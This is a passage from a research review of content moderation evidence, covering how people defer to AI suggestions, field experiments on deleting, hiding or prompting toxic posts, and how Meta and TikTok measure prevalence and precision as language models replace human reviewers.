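| All | 61.8% | 61.7% | 61.8% | 66.5% |

On hard toxic posts, expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points and machine explanations by 2.4. The machine explanations made workers slightly less accurate on hard harmless posts, so these explanations had no overall effect on accuracy. Any kind of hint also increased the typical time per post from about 11 seconds to 15.

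The machine explanations were right for only 60% of the hard toxic posts. One post joked that in Alabama a dating site and a family-tree site are the same website. GPT-3.5 explained it as a harmless joke about two unrelated sites, and 39.8% of the workers who saw that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw none. Current models would probably explain such jokes better. The expert explanations were all correct, so they show roughly the most that hints of this kind could achieve. Workers who saw them still chose the right action for only about half of the hard toxic posts.

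### Deference to the model

People often accept a suggestion because it is there. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with 450 people in Germany, who reported illegal posts on a mock social network and chose the law that each post broke. Some had no help, some saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, and others saw AI arguments for and against several laws. Each person with AI help received good advice on one illegal post and bad advice on another.

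| Share who chose the right law | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| When the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The first row's gap could be chance, but the second row's is too large for that. If q is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the two designs do equally well when

86.7q + 46.0(1 − q) = 82.0q + 74.0(1 − q)

which gives q ≈ 0.86. On these figures, a single suggestion is better only if the AI is right more than 86% of the time, and a model may well fall short of that on the hard cases that a platform sends to people. Arguments for and against took longer to read, however, and didn't reliably reduce calls for severe action when the AI suggested too broad a law.

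The effort it takes to disagree with an AI also affects how many of its errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. People who had to supply the correct figure whenever they reported an error let more errors through. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. A moderation tool that asks moderators to justify a decision only when they overrule the model could have the same effect, though the study didn't test moderation.

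People can defer to AI even more when there is no single right answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowd workers to tag the themes in conversations about health and vaccines. The workers' majority vote included 40% of the tags GPT-4 proposed when they hadn't seen its suggestions, and 81–87% when they had. Workers who saw the suggestions felt more confident but weren't faster.

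Showing workers a model's suggestions can therefore make the model look better without improving it. On a measure that combines precision and recall, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions may have helped some workers notice themes they would otherwise have missed, so the extra agreement isn't necessarily all error. But a company that tested its toxicity model against such labels would partly be measuring how much the model had influenced the workers.

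People don't always defer to AI. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court work, people helped by an AI caught most of its mistakes and generally did better than either the AI alone or people without it. The result may not carry over to toxic language, since a legal requirement may be easier to verify than whether a joke is hateful.

### Dividing the work

The case for routing is strongest when a model dismisses unfounded reports and people decide on removals. But routing makes hints riskier, because people get the cases on which the model is least reliable. The raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* were better than the AI on those items, so a suggested verdict could make them less accurate. Highlighted passages or arguments on both sides are safer than a verdict. A platform could also record the rater's own judgement before showing any hint, although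 none of these experiments tested that.

Auditors should label posts without seeing the model's hints, which will otherwise influence the labels meant to expose its mistakes. Their sample should include posts that the model labelled harmless with high confidence. AI should fully replace human raters only for narrow rules on which such audits keep finding few errors, and this evidence doesn't yet support doing so for hate speech.

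## Field studies of what moderation changes on platforms

Comparing human raters with AI labellers shows how often each makes the right decision, but not how users respond when a platform acts on those decisions. To measure that response, researchers need two groups of users who are alike except for the moderation they encounter. They can get such groups from random assignment, a cutoff in a classifier's scores, or an outside event such as a new law.

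### Facebook comments near the deletion score

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) examined how deleting a Facebook comment affects the commenter's later behaviour. A Facebook classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid a comment from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the commenter. Because people who post threats differ from other users in many ways, the study compared comments with almost the same score. A comment just above the deletion threshold is hardly worse than one just below it, so if commenters' later behaviour changes abruptly at that score, deletion is the likely cause.

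The cutoff isn't perfectly sharp. User reports can get a comment deleted below it, and other systems can spare a comment above it. The researchers therefore divided the jump in later behaviour by the jump in the chance of deletion. Suppose Facebook deletes 20% of comments just below the threshold and 70% just above it, and authors just above it go on to commit 0.06 fewer violations on average. The effect of one deletion is then

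0.06 / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.12 fewer violations

The data covered 412 million comments by adults in the United States in the summer of 2022. Among people without a recent violation, a deletion reduced violations over the next week by about 0.12, from an average of 0.23 for those just below the deletion threshold. It also reduced the number of comments and posts they wrote by 4.6, from an average of 13. Part of the improvement came from people posting less, so violations per comment or post fell less steeply, from about 1.8% to 1.3%.

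After four weeks, deletion still clearly reduced violations, but it no longer clearly reduced comments. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deters people from breaking rules but not from commenting. The evidence about commenting is weaker, because the four-week estimate is compatible with effects ranging from ten fewer comments to six more.

Deletion also changed how other people behaved. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, it reduced later violations by about 0.95, from an average of 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. Most of that reduction remained when the researchers left out the original author's comments, which suggests that one threat provokes others. They found no reliable effect in longer threads.

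Hiding a comment had no measurable effect on its author or its thread. The warning may matter more than the comment's disappearance, but Facebook hid milder comments than it deleted, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The study counted a violation only when Facebook hid or deleted a later comment, so someone who learned to word threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have stopped making them.

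### Reporting hateful tweets

Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, tested the effects of reporting hate speech. The registered plan, *Content Moderation and Online Behavior* (2021), was to collect a daily sample of Twitter users who had posted hate speech and report a random half of them. Reporting made Twitter more likely to remove the posts but didn't change how active the users were or how likely they were to post hate again.

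In ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022), Jiménez-Durán found that reporting hateful replies increased the time the attacked users spent on Twitter by 13 minutes a week, or 13%. This doesn't prove that they felt better, but it is what one would expect if abuse had been driving them away.

The result for authors doesn't contradict the Facebook study. A report only raises the chance of removal, so the reported group included authors whose posts stayed up, which would dilute any effect of removal. The experiment varied whether Twitter received a report, not whether a person or a program reviewed it.

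### Hiding toxic posts from readers

A platform can also hide a post without telling its author, which affects only the people who would have read it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested this without the platforms' help in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks if a classifier predicted that more than 30% of raters would call it toxic.

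People in this group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9%. The average toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension hid none of their own posts. Toxicity therefore seems to spread from what people read to what they write. This may be partly because people can't answer an insult in kind if they never see it.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) found no such change in two much larger trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. In the first trial, the filter hid a comment only after a user had reported it and a model had predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. Many people had read the comments by then, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the second, the filter scored posts with Perspective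 as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither filter measurably changed how often people visited, how much they read or wrote, or how many offensive posts they created.

| | Browser extension | Second Nextdoor trial |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 742 | 100,000 |
| Score at which the filter acted | Above 0.3 | 0.70 or more |
| Share of content affected | 7% of posts, comments and replies | About 0.06% of post views |
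| Time or visits | 9% less time on Facebook | No measurable change |
| Users' own toxicity | 25–30% lower | No measurable change |

Grüning and Katsaros conclude that hiding posts without telling anyone doesn't change behaviour, even when the filter is strong. But the filter removed 95% of offensive posts when these accounted for fewer than one in 1,700 post views in the group without it. The extension hid over a hundred times as large a share of what its users would have seen.

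The second trial could also have missed a moderate effect on what people wrote. It could reliably detect only changes of at least 0.02 standard deviations, which for offensive comments is about 0.001 per user. The average was only 0.002 per user, so the trial could easily have missed a drop of a quarter. It gives stronger evidence that a platform can hide its most offensive posts without losing visitors.

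Hiding toxic posts doesn't necessarily make readers feel better. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit. For some, an extension hid posts and comments that Perspective scored above 0.33. After six weeks, their symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse than in the comparison group. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. A separate group had a similar share of posts hidden at random and showed no such change, so seeing fewer posts doesn't explain the result.

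The group with filtered feeds also felt lonelier. The harm was greater for people whose feeds came more from peers than from celebrities and organisations. The researchers think that hostile posts can show people what their friends and political allies care about, and they suggest labelling toxic posts so that users can decide whether to read them. These findings are a serious objection to assuming that less toxic text means less harm. However, the trial measured symptoms with questionnaires and studied people who read toxic posts in general, not people under attack.

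*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested reordered feeds for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. It randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative lowered toxic posts and raised those that Perspective's newer classifiers rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned. It reduced hostility between supporters of different parties, but the study can't separate the effect of lowering toxic posts from that of raising the others. Across all five alternatives, the study found no effect on well-being. This doesn't conflict with the mental health trial, because only one of the five targeted toxicity, and it left toxic posts in the feed.

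### Asking authors to think again

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes an experiment Twitter ran with 219,052 users who had written, but not yet posted, a reply that a classifier flagged as offensive. A random half saw a message asking whether they wanted to review the reply, with buttons to edit it, delete it or send it anyway. People had labelled the tweets used to train the classifier, and in a check before the trial, a majority of five raters agreed with its label on 95% of the replies it flagged.

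Over six weeks, the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, while their total number of replies didn't measurably change. They sent 69% of the prompted replies unaltered, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revisions, 37 were less offensive than the original and three were more offensive. Another 18 only disguised a swearword, for example with asterisks.

The overall effect is small partly because the prompt reached few replies. Users in the unprompted group sent an average of 6.2 offensive replies but wrote only about two that qualified for a prompt, partly because Twitter limited prompts to two a day. The count could also overstate the prompt's effect, because the researchers measured offensiveness with the same classifier that triggered the prompts, and a disguised swearword might escape it.

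Some of the benefit seems to have lasted beyond the prompted reply. The number of users who wrote a fifth qualifying reply was 13% lower in the prompted group. Other people's answers were also slightly less likely to be offensive, at 2.9% compared with 3.1% in the unprompted group. But each time people saw the prompt, they became more likely to send their reply unaltered, so its effect might fade if it were used permanently. Twitter employed all three researchers and paid for the study.

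### Bans, a law and a change of owner

Some changes are too large for a platform to assign at random, such as Reddit's 2015 ban of several prominent communities. Grüning and Katsaros cite a 2017 study by Chandrasekharan and colleagues, which found that users who stayed on Reddit posted less hate speech after the ban. Because Reddit banned whole communities, the result is little evidence of how well raters judge individual posts.

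From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) exposed large platforms to fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful content within 24 hours of a user's report. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) used Perspective to score the toxicity of tweets containing the German word for "refugee". They compared users likely to be affected by the law with other users, before and after it took effect. Toxicity fell by 19% of the average score among users who had previously posted the most toxic tweets, and by 5% among followers of the far-right party AfD.

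The second figure is more reliable because the researchers chose those people by the party they follow. People chosen for an unusually toxic record tend to look milder later even if nothing else changes, because some of them were having an exceptional period. For both figures, the researchers could see only tweets that had survived, so they can't tell whether Twitter removed the worst ones or people stopped writing them. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared German Twitter users with Austrian ones to study the same law, and also found that tweets about migration became less hateful.

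Jiménez Durán and colleagues then looked for an effect offline, using records of 10,080 attacks and other incidents aimed at refugees. After the law, incidents fell by 1% for each standard deviation in a municipality's number of AfD Facebook followers per head. They also compared Germany with a weighted mix of other countries that matched its earlier hate crime rates, and estimated about 250 fewer violent hate crimes of all kinds each year.

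The estimated effect was twice as large for incidents with several perpetrators as for those with one, and surveys showed no improvement in attitudes to refugees. This suggests that the law made attacks harder to organise without changing people's minds. That explanation is plausible, but an effect of 1% is small enough that some other change in AfD strongholds could have caused it, such as the party's success in the federal election of September 2017, just before the law took effect. The researchers adjusted for local election results and found that municipalities with many followers and those with few had followed similar trends before the law, which makes these alternatives less likely.

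X, formerly Twitter, changed in the opposite direction. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, most of its staff left, including many who worked on safety. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) followed users who had posted hateful tweets that autumn and found that the hateful share of their tweets quadrupled immediately after the purchase. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller but lasting increase. Until at least May 2023, the weekly number of hateful posts was about 50% higher than in the months before the purchase. Total posts rose by only 8%, so hateful posts became about 39% more common relative to all posts.

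Hickey and colleagues don't attribute the increase to any particular policy. It began just before the purchase, and the staff, the rules and the users all changed at about the same time, so these counts can't show how much of it came from losing human moderators.

### Displacement to other sites

A platform can become less toxic because its users behave better or because the worst of them go elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 users each post ten hateful comments a month. After a ban, 600 leave and post as much hate on another site, while the remaining 400 each post five a month.

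| Hateful comments a month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original platform | 10,000 | 2,000 | −80% |
| Other site | 0 | 6,000 | |
| Both | 10,000 | 8,000 | −20% |

A study of only the original platform would show a drop of 80%, four times the real reduction. The ban could still help the people the banned users had been attacking if fewer of those people saw the new site. The Reddit finding is limited in the same way, because it covers only users who stayed and doesn't show what the others did after leaving.

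The browser extension experiment measured movement between sites directly. Participants whose feeds it filtered spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit. The extension didn't filter those sites, so they may have read some toxic content there instead. But this shift can't easily explain why their own posts on Facebook and Twitter became milder, unless they posted their angriest comments on Reddit instead.

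An abstract in *Student Scholar Symposium Abstracts and Posters* argues that NetzDG pushed anti-immigration talk into private apps such as Telegram. It relies on a 2021 survey in which people who used these apps for politics were more likely to support the AfD. A single survey taken after the law can't show that the law caused anyone to move. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that the regulated platforms gained 8.1% more users relative to other sites and countries, so users did not leave in large numbers, although a small hateful minority could have.

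The hate crime figures are the best check on displacement to other platforms, because they include attacks regardless of where the perpetrators planned them. If the whole conversation had moved to Telegram and continued as before, attacks should not have fallen.

Displacement is a weaker explanation for the rise on X. If milder users had left for rivals such as Bluesky, the hateful share of posts would have risen, but not the number of hateful posts. However, new or returning hateful users could have increased that number.

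### The missing test of human judgement

These studies test removals, hiding and warnings, but they seldom show what human raters contribute to the result.

| Study | What picked out the posts | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Facebook's classifier | Reports caused some deletions below the cutoff |
| Jiménez-Durán | Reports from the experimenter | Reports prompted Twitter to act |
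| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, engagement trial | Classifier | Earlier ratings trained it |
| Grüning and Katsaros, first trial | User reports and a model | The model predicted moderators' votes |
| Grüning and Katsaros, second trial | Perspective | Earlier ratings trained it |
| Katsaros and colleagues | Classifier | Earlier labels trained it, and the author decided |
| Jiménez Durán and colleagues | User reports | Platforms reviewed reports, usually with human staff |

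Most of the filters were trained on human ratings, so those ratings probably contributed to some of the effects. But no study compared such a filter with one trained on different labels, and none randomly assigned similar posts to either a human reviewer or software.

*Who, Why, and How* (2026) compares users' behaviour after a removal by a bot, by a moderator's personal account or by an account shared by a team of moderators. Users whose post was removed by a bot were more likely to follow the rules afterwards, by 4.5 percentage points than those moderated by a personal account and by 7.8 points than those moderated by a team account. They were also less likely to withdraw from the discussion. The paper suggests that people take a bot's decision less personally. This is evidence that it matters who delivers a decision, but it does not show whether bots judge better than moderators, since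 a moderator may have written the rule that the bot applies.

A platform could isolate the effect of human judgement with an experiment on posts that its classifier scores as borderline. It would randomly assign the people who wrote them to two groups. Software alone would decide which posts to delete in one group, and human reviewers would decide in the other, applying the same policy without seeing the classifier's score. The platform would delete the same share of posts in both groups, equally quickly and with the same notice, so that only the choice of posts differed. It would leave urgent threats out of the experiment and remove them as usual.

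Independent raters, including members of the groups under attack, would then judge the users' later posts and a sample of the removals without knowing who had made each decision. The platform would also ask the people attacked how they were doing, and volunteers could let a browser extension record what they posted on other sites. A third group, in which a language model applied the policy, would show whether reviewers improve on the best available software.

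Such a test would have to be large. Suppose reviewers and software choose differently on a fifth of posts, so that a tenth are deleted only by reviewers and a tenth only by software. Assume also that the reviewers are always right when the two differ, that a deserved deletion prevents 0.117 violations, as at Facebook's cutoff, and that an undeserved one prevents none. The groups would then differ by only 0.0117 violations per author. The Facebook results imply a standard deviation of about 1.08, so an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires

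2 × 7.85 × (1.08 / 0.0117)² ≈ 134,000 authors in each group

where 7.85 is the standard multiplier for an 80% chance at the usual 5% cutoff. Only a large platform could do this, and it would need even more people if it assigned whole communities to stop one group's deletions from affecting the other. Finding out whether reviewers make fewer wrongful removals would be much easier. If 30% of the software's removals were wrong and 20% of the reviewers', about 300 removals from each group would probably reveal it.

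The platform could test the effect of human labelling by training one classifier on human labels and another on AI labels, then randomly assigning users to one or the other.

None of these field studies involved a chatbot. A chatbot's developer could run such a study by randomly assigning customers to versions trained with or without people's comparisons of which responses are less harmful, then measuring both how users fared and how often the chatbot wrote abuse.

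## Company figures and outside counts from platforms in use

Several platforms regularly publish figures on how much abuse their users see and how many of their removals are mistakes. These figures cover far more people than any field experiment could. But they also depend on raters, who judge a sample of posts, so a change in raters can make a platform seem to have become safer or more dangerous.

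### How a platform measures its own safety

Meta estimates the prevalence of violating content by having reviewers label a sample of views on Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, the company publishes a range, such as 0.10–0.11%, to allow for chance in the sampling. A purely random sample would need about 1.6 million views to give a range that narrow, so for some categories Meta samples more heavily where violations are more common, for example in Groups.

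To measure precision, reviewers relabel a sample of removed items. For both measures, Meta may have two people check an item and a third settle any disagreement.

The published ranges account for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sampled views contain violations. Reviewers spot 70 of them and wrongly flag 20 harmless views, so measured prevalence is 0.090%. If better training helps them spot 95 and they still wrongly flag 20, measured prevalence rises 28%, to 0.115%, although users saw the same content.

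Meta's *Precision* says that labelling mistakes could affect precision too, but typically don't. They could easily raise measured precision if reviewers tended to approve earlier decisions. If 82% of removals were right and reviewers approved half of the wrong ones, measured precision would be 91%.

Some companies now use a language model to label content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, that samples views every day and has a model label them. Human labels alone would make daily figures too expensive. According to the paper, the model's judgements can drift when its developer updates it or when the content or policy changes, so people must keep checking them.

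### Meta's looser rules and retrained reviewers

Meta has long treated prevalence as its main measure of safety. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Meta reported that it found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it, but admitted that this percentage didn't show what it was missing. Its *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) called prevalence the best answer to "How safe is the platform?"

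In January 2025 Meta dropped restrictions on some criticism of immigrants, women and transgender people, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. It also limited automatic detection to severe violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism, and would review lesser ones only after a user reported them. Users therefore had to find more of the abuse themselves.

Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) compares the six months before and after Meta changed its moderation rules. Automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, while public reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, which did not make up the difference. Some of the fall in removals must be due to posts that the new rules allow.

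Looser rules can also reduce measured prevalence directly, because a view counts only if the content breaks the rules in force. Suppose 20 of every 100,000 views show posts that are hateful under the old rules, and the new rules allow the posts in 5 of those views. Measured prevalence drops from 0.020% to 0.015%, even though people see the same posts. If it stays at 0.020%, people are seeing more posts that break the old rules.

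By August 2025, mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% on a weekly basis, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many posts Meta still removed, since halving removals at the same precision would halve the mistakes. The report also described a drawback of the change, which was that Facebook users saw more violent and graphic content. Views of nudity on Instagram also appeared to rise, but Meta attributed this to better measurement and said there was no actual increase.

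Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) showed higher prevalence of nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and of bullying and harassment on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta gave the same reason for a rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%.

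The explanation is plausible, and a company could test it by having the retrained reviewers relabel the previous quarter's sample. The figures in this table are invented.

| Sample | Labelled before retraining | Labelled after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | 0.090% | 0.115% |
| Third quarter | | 0.120% |

A published series would jump from 0.090% to 0.120%. The second column shows that only 0.005 points of that 0.030-point increase came from a change in what users saw. Meta's summaries give its conclusion without such a comparison, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise in bullying and harassment was real.

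Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, shows the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But it had announced in March that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. If similar models remove posts and label the samples used to measure prevalence, a post that both misread stays up and is counted as harmless. The change in labelling could then explain part of the fall, though Meta may well have removed more nudity too.

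### What a precision of 91% leaves out

Meta first published worldwide precision, the share of its removals that were correct, in its report on the third quarter of 2025. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. In the first half of 2026, it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

Meta also presented the 2025 mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people had posted. Both descriptions are correct, but this one makes the problem look small because most posts don't come close to breaking a rule. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports that the company counted at least 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or more than 570,000 a day in total. Later that year, a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for what Meta described as a very brief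 period.

Precision can't reveal how much hate speech a platform misses, because it is calculated only from posts that the platform removed. Here are two invented platforms with the same precision:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts removed as hateful | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Correct removals | 910 | 8,190 |
| Precision | 91% | 91% |
| Recall | 9% | 82% |

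Meta's decision to concentrate automatic detection on severe cases may have worked partly like a higher threshold, raising precision at the expense of recall.

An average over all kinds of content can also hide poor decisions about hate speech. If 95% of a platform's removals are for other violations and 93% of those are correct, overall precision will be 91% even if only 53% of its hate speech removals are correct. The hateful conduct page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists prevalence, the amount of content acted on, the share found before users reported it, appeals and restored posts, but not precision.

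### Language models take over review

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside review firms. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to replace its existing methods only after a model has consistently done better in all its tests. In one early test, AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's other published results concerned scams, impersonation and stolen accounts. It published none on hate speech, where people were hardest to replace in the independent tests of AI labellers.

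heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), summarising a Financial Times investigation, reports that by the summer language models had replaced people for half of all review requests. Meta's target for some kinds of content was nine in ten by the end of the year. The company had trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so the reviewers' judgements, including any prejudices, could still influence outcomes after the reviewers had left. The newspaper's sources thought Meta was replacing reviewers mainly to help pay for its investment in AI, which Meta denies.

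Meta's main evidence for the change is that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. If reviewers made 100 errors on a set of posts, the models would make 87. If reviewers found 700 violations, the models would find 770. Meta tests its models against the decisions of its most experienced reviewers, so a bias those reviewers share would count as correct. An average improvement can also hide worse results for some users, as in this invented example:

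| | Share of posts | Reviewers' error rate | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Other languages | 20% | 10% | 11.5% |
| All posts | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |

The model makes 13% fewer errors overall but 15% more in languages other than English.

Meta employees described a problem of this kind in interviews with The Guardian in November 2026, which Dupré (2026) recounts in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They complained that the AI systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some teams had lost half their staff, and users found it harder to get a mistake corrected. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Meta denied that its moderation was failing and repeated its 13% and 10% figures.

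The employees and the company could both be right, as the invented example shows. Unnamed staff who are losing colleagues have a reason to stress the failures, and a few interviews can't establish an error rate. But these employees see cases that outsiders don't, and Meta could answer them by publishing error rates for each language. Instead, it points out that the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Coverage doesn't show how often the systems make mistakes in a language, such as misunderstanding jokes.

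*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship, recorded 210 wrongful or controversial account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. These figures are weak evidence about the filter, because more people may have known where to report a takedown and the count doesn't show how many of the accounts had broken the rules.

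*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during its national day of action in October. Meta first attributed the suspension to unusually heavy activity on the account, then the next day to a security system that had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. In Brazil, after President Lula's campaign complained of restrictions, Meta told the electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. These cases show that Meta can provide quick human review when a court is watching, which most users can't expect, but neither shows that a hate speech filter failed.

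### Threats against members of Congress

The most prominent outside count of abuse on Facebook comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter moderation. Its public letter *Meta must stop enabling violent threats & abuse* summarises its analysis of nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress from both parties. In the six months after Meta's January 2025 changes, violent threats and hate quadrupled, while bullying and harassment doubled.

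According to Ynetnews, the Center chose 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives and used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, to classify the comments. A manual check found an accuracy of about 79%. This is probably the share of flagged comments that people confirmed, since a program that flagged nothing would be right about 99% of the time. If that share was the same in both periods, the errors wouldn't affect the size of the increase.

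A bigger difficulty is that the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Meta had begun recommending political posts again, so more people saw the politicians' posts. The table combines Ynetnews' counts with the overall totals in Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen*. Its last two columns adjust for the number of comments.

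| | Before | After | Before, per 100,000 comments | After, per 100,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 314 | 536 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 1,091 | 1,393 |

Relative to all comments, threats and hate each became about 70% more common, while bullying and harassment didn't change. These adjusted figures are better for judging whether conversations became more hostile. The raw counts matter too, because a politician who gets four times as many threats is no safer when harmless comments have also increased.

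Neither set of figures can show that weaker moderation caused the increase. The first period included the 2024 election and the second included the start of a new presidency, so people had different things to be angry about. The Center had no comparison group, such as comments to the same politicians on a platform that kept its rules. If it collected all the comments at the same time, the older ones had more time to disappear, which would make the first period look milder than it was.

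A Meta spokesman replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports. He declined to address the Center's claims because Meta hadn't received the report before publication, although the news agency AFP had sent Meta a copy. According to Ynetnews, the magazine WIRED reported that Meta had received specific examples of the comments in advance, and that many of them disappeared shortly before publication.

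Meta's reply and the Center's count could both be correct. Prevalence covers all views on Meta's platforms, so abuse of 100 politicians could multiply without noticeably changing it. Meta mentions posts and enlarged photos or videos when describing what counts as a view, but not comments, which the Center studied. Hateful conduct is also a separate category from violent threats, and Meta had narrowed its definition of hateful conduct.

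### TikTok and the European reports

TikTok relies on automation even more than Meta does. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. In August 2025, TikTok had announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that people protect the public from what the software misses. The 97% figure doesn't measure that contribution, because it counts easy and difficult removals equally.

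The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each EU language and how often their automated decisions are wrong. TikTok moderates content in more than 70 languages, but Euronews (2024) noted that it listed no moderators for Irish or Maltese. Without people who know a language, a company can't reliably check what its filter does in that language. Errors in a language with few posts would also barely change the EU-wide error rate. If one in a thousand decisions involved a Maltese post and 30% of those decisions were wrong, they would add only 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate.

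TikTok's EU moderation workforce was already shrinking before the London announcement. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* lists 5,807 moderators in December 2024, down from 6,354 in the previous report. TikTok reported that its automated moderation was 99.1% accurate in the second half of 2024.

Social Media Today reports that in the second half of 2025, TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of these decisions were "confirmed as correct". The error rate rose from 0.9% a year earlier to 2.4%. This evidence alone does not show that the job cuts caused the rise, because Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that the later total included comments for the first time. Short comments are often hard to judge without the conversation around them. The report counts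 about 112 million removals, so an error rate of 2.4% would mean roughly 2.5 million wrong automated decisions in six months.

The accuracy figures from TikTok (97.6%) and Meta (91%) aren't directly comparable, because TikTok's covers automated decisions in the EU, while Meta's covers removals worldwide by software and people. The figures also depend on how each company checks its decisions. A company that counted every removal as correct unless an appeal succeeded would report a much higher figure than one that relabelled a random sample.

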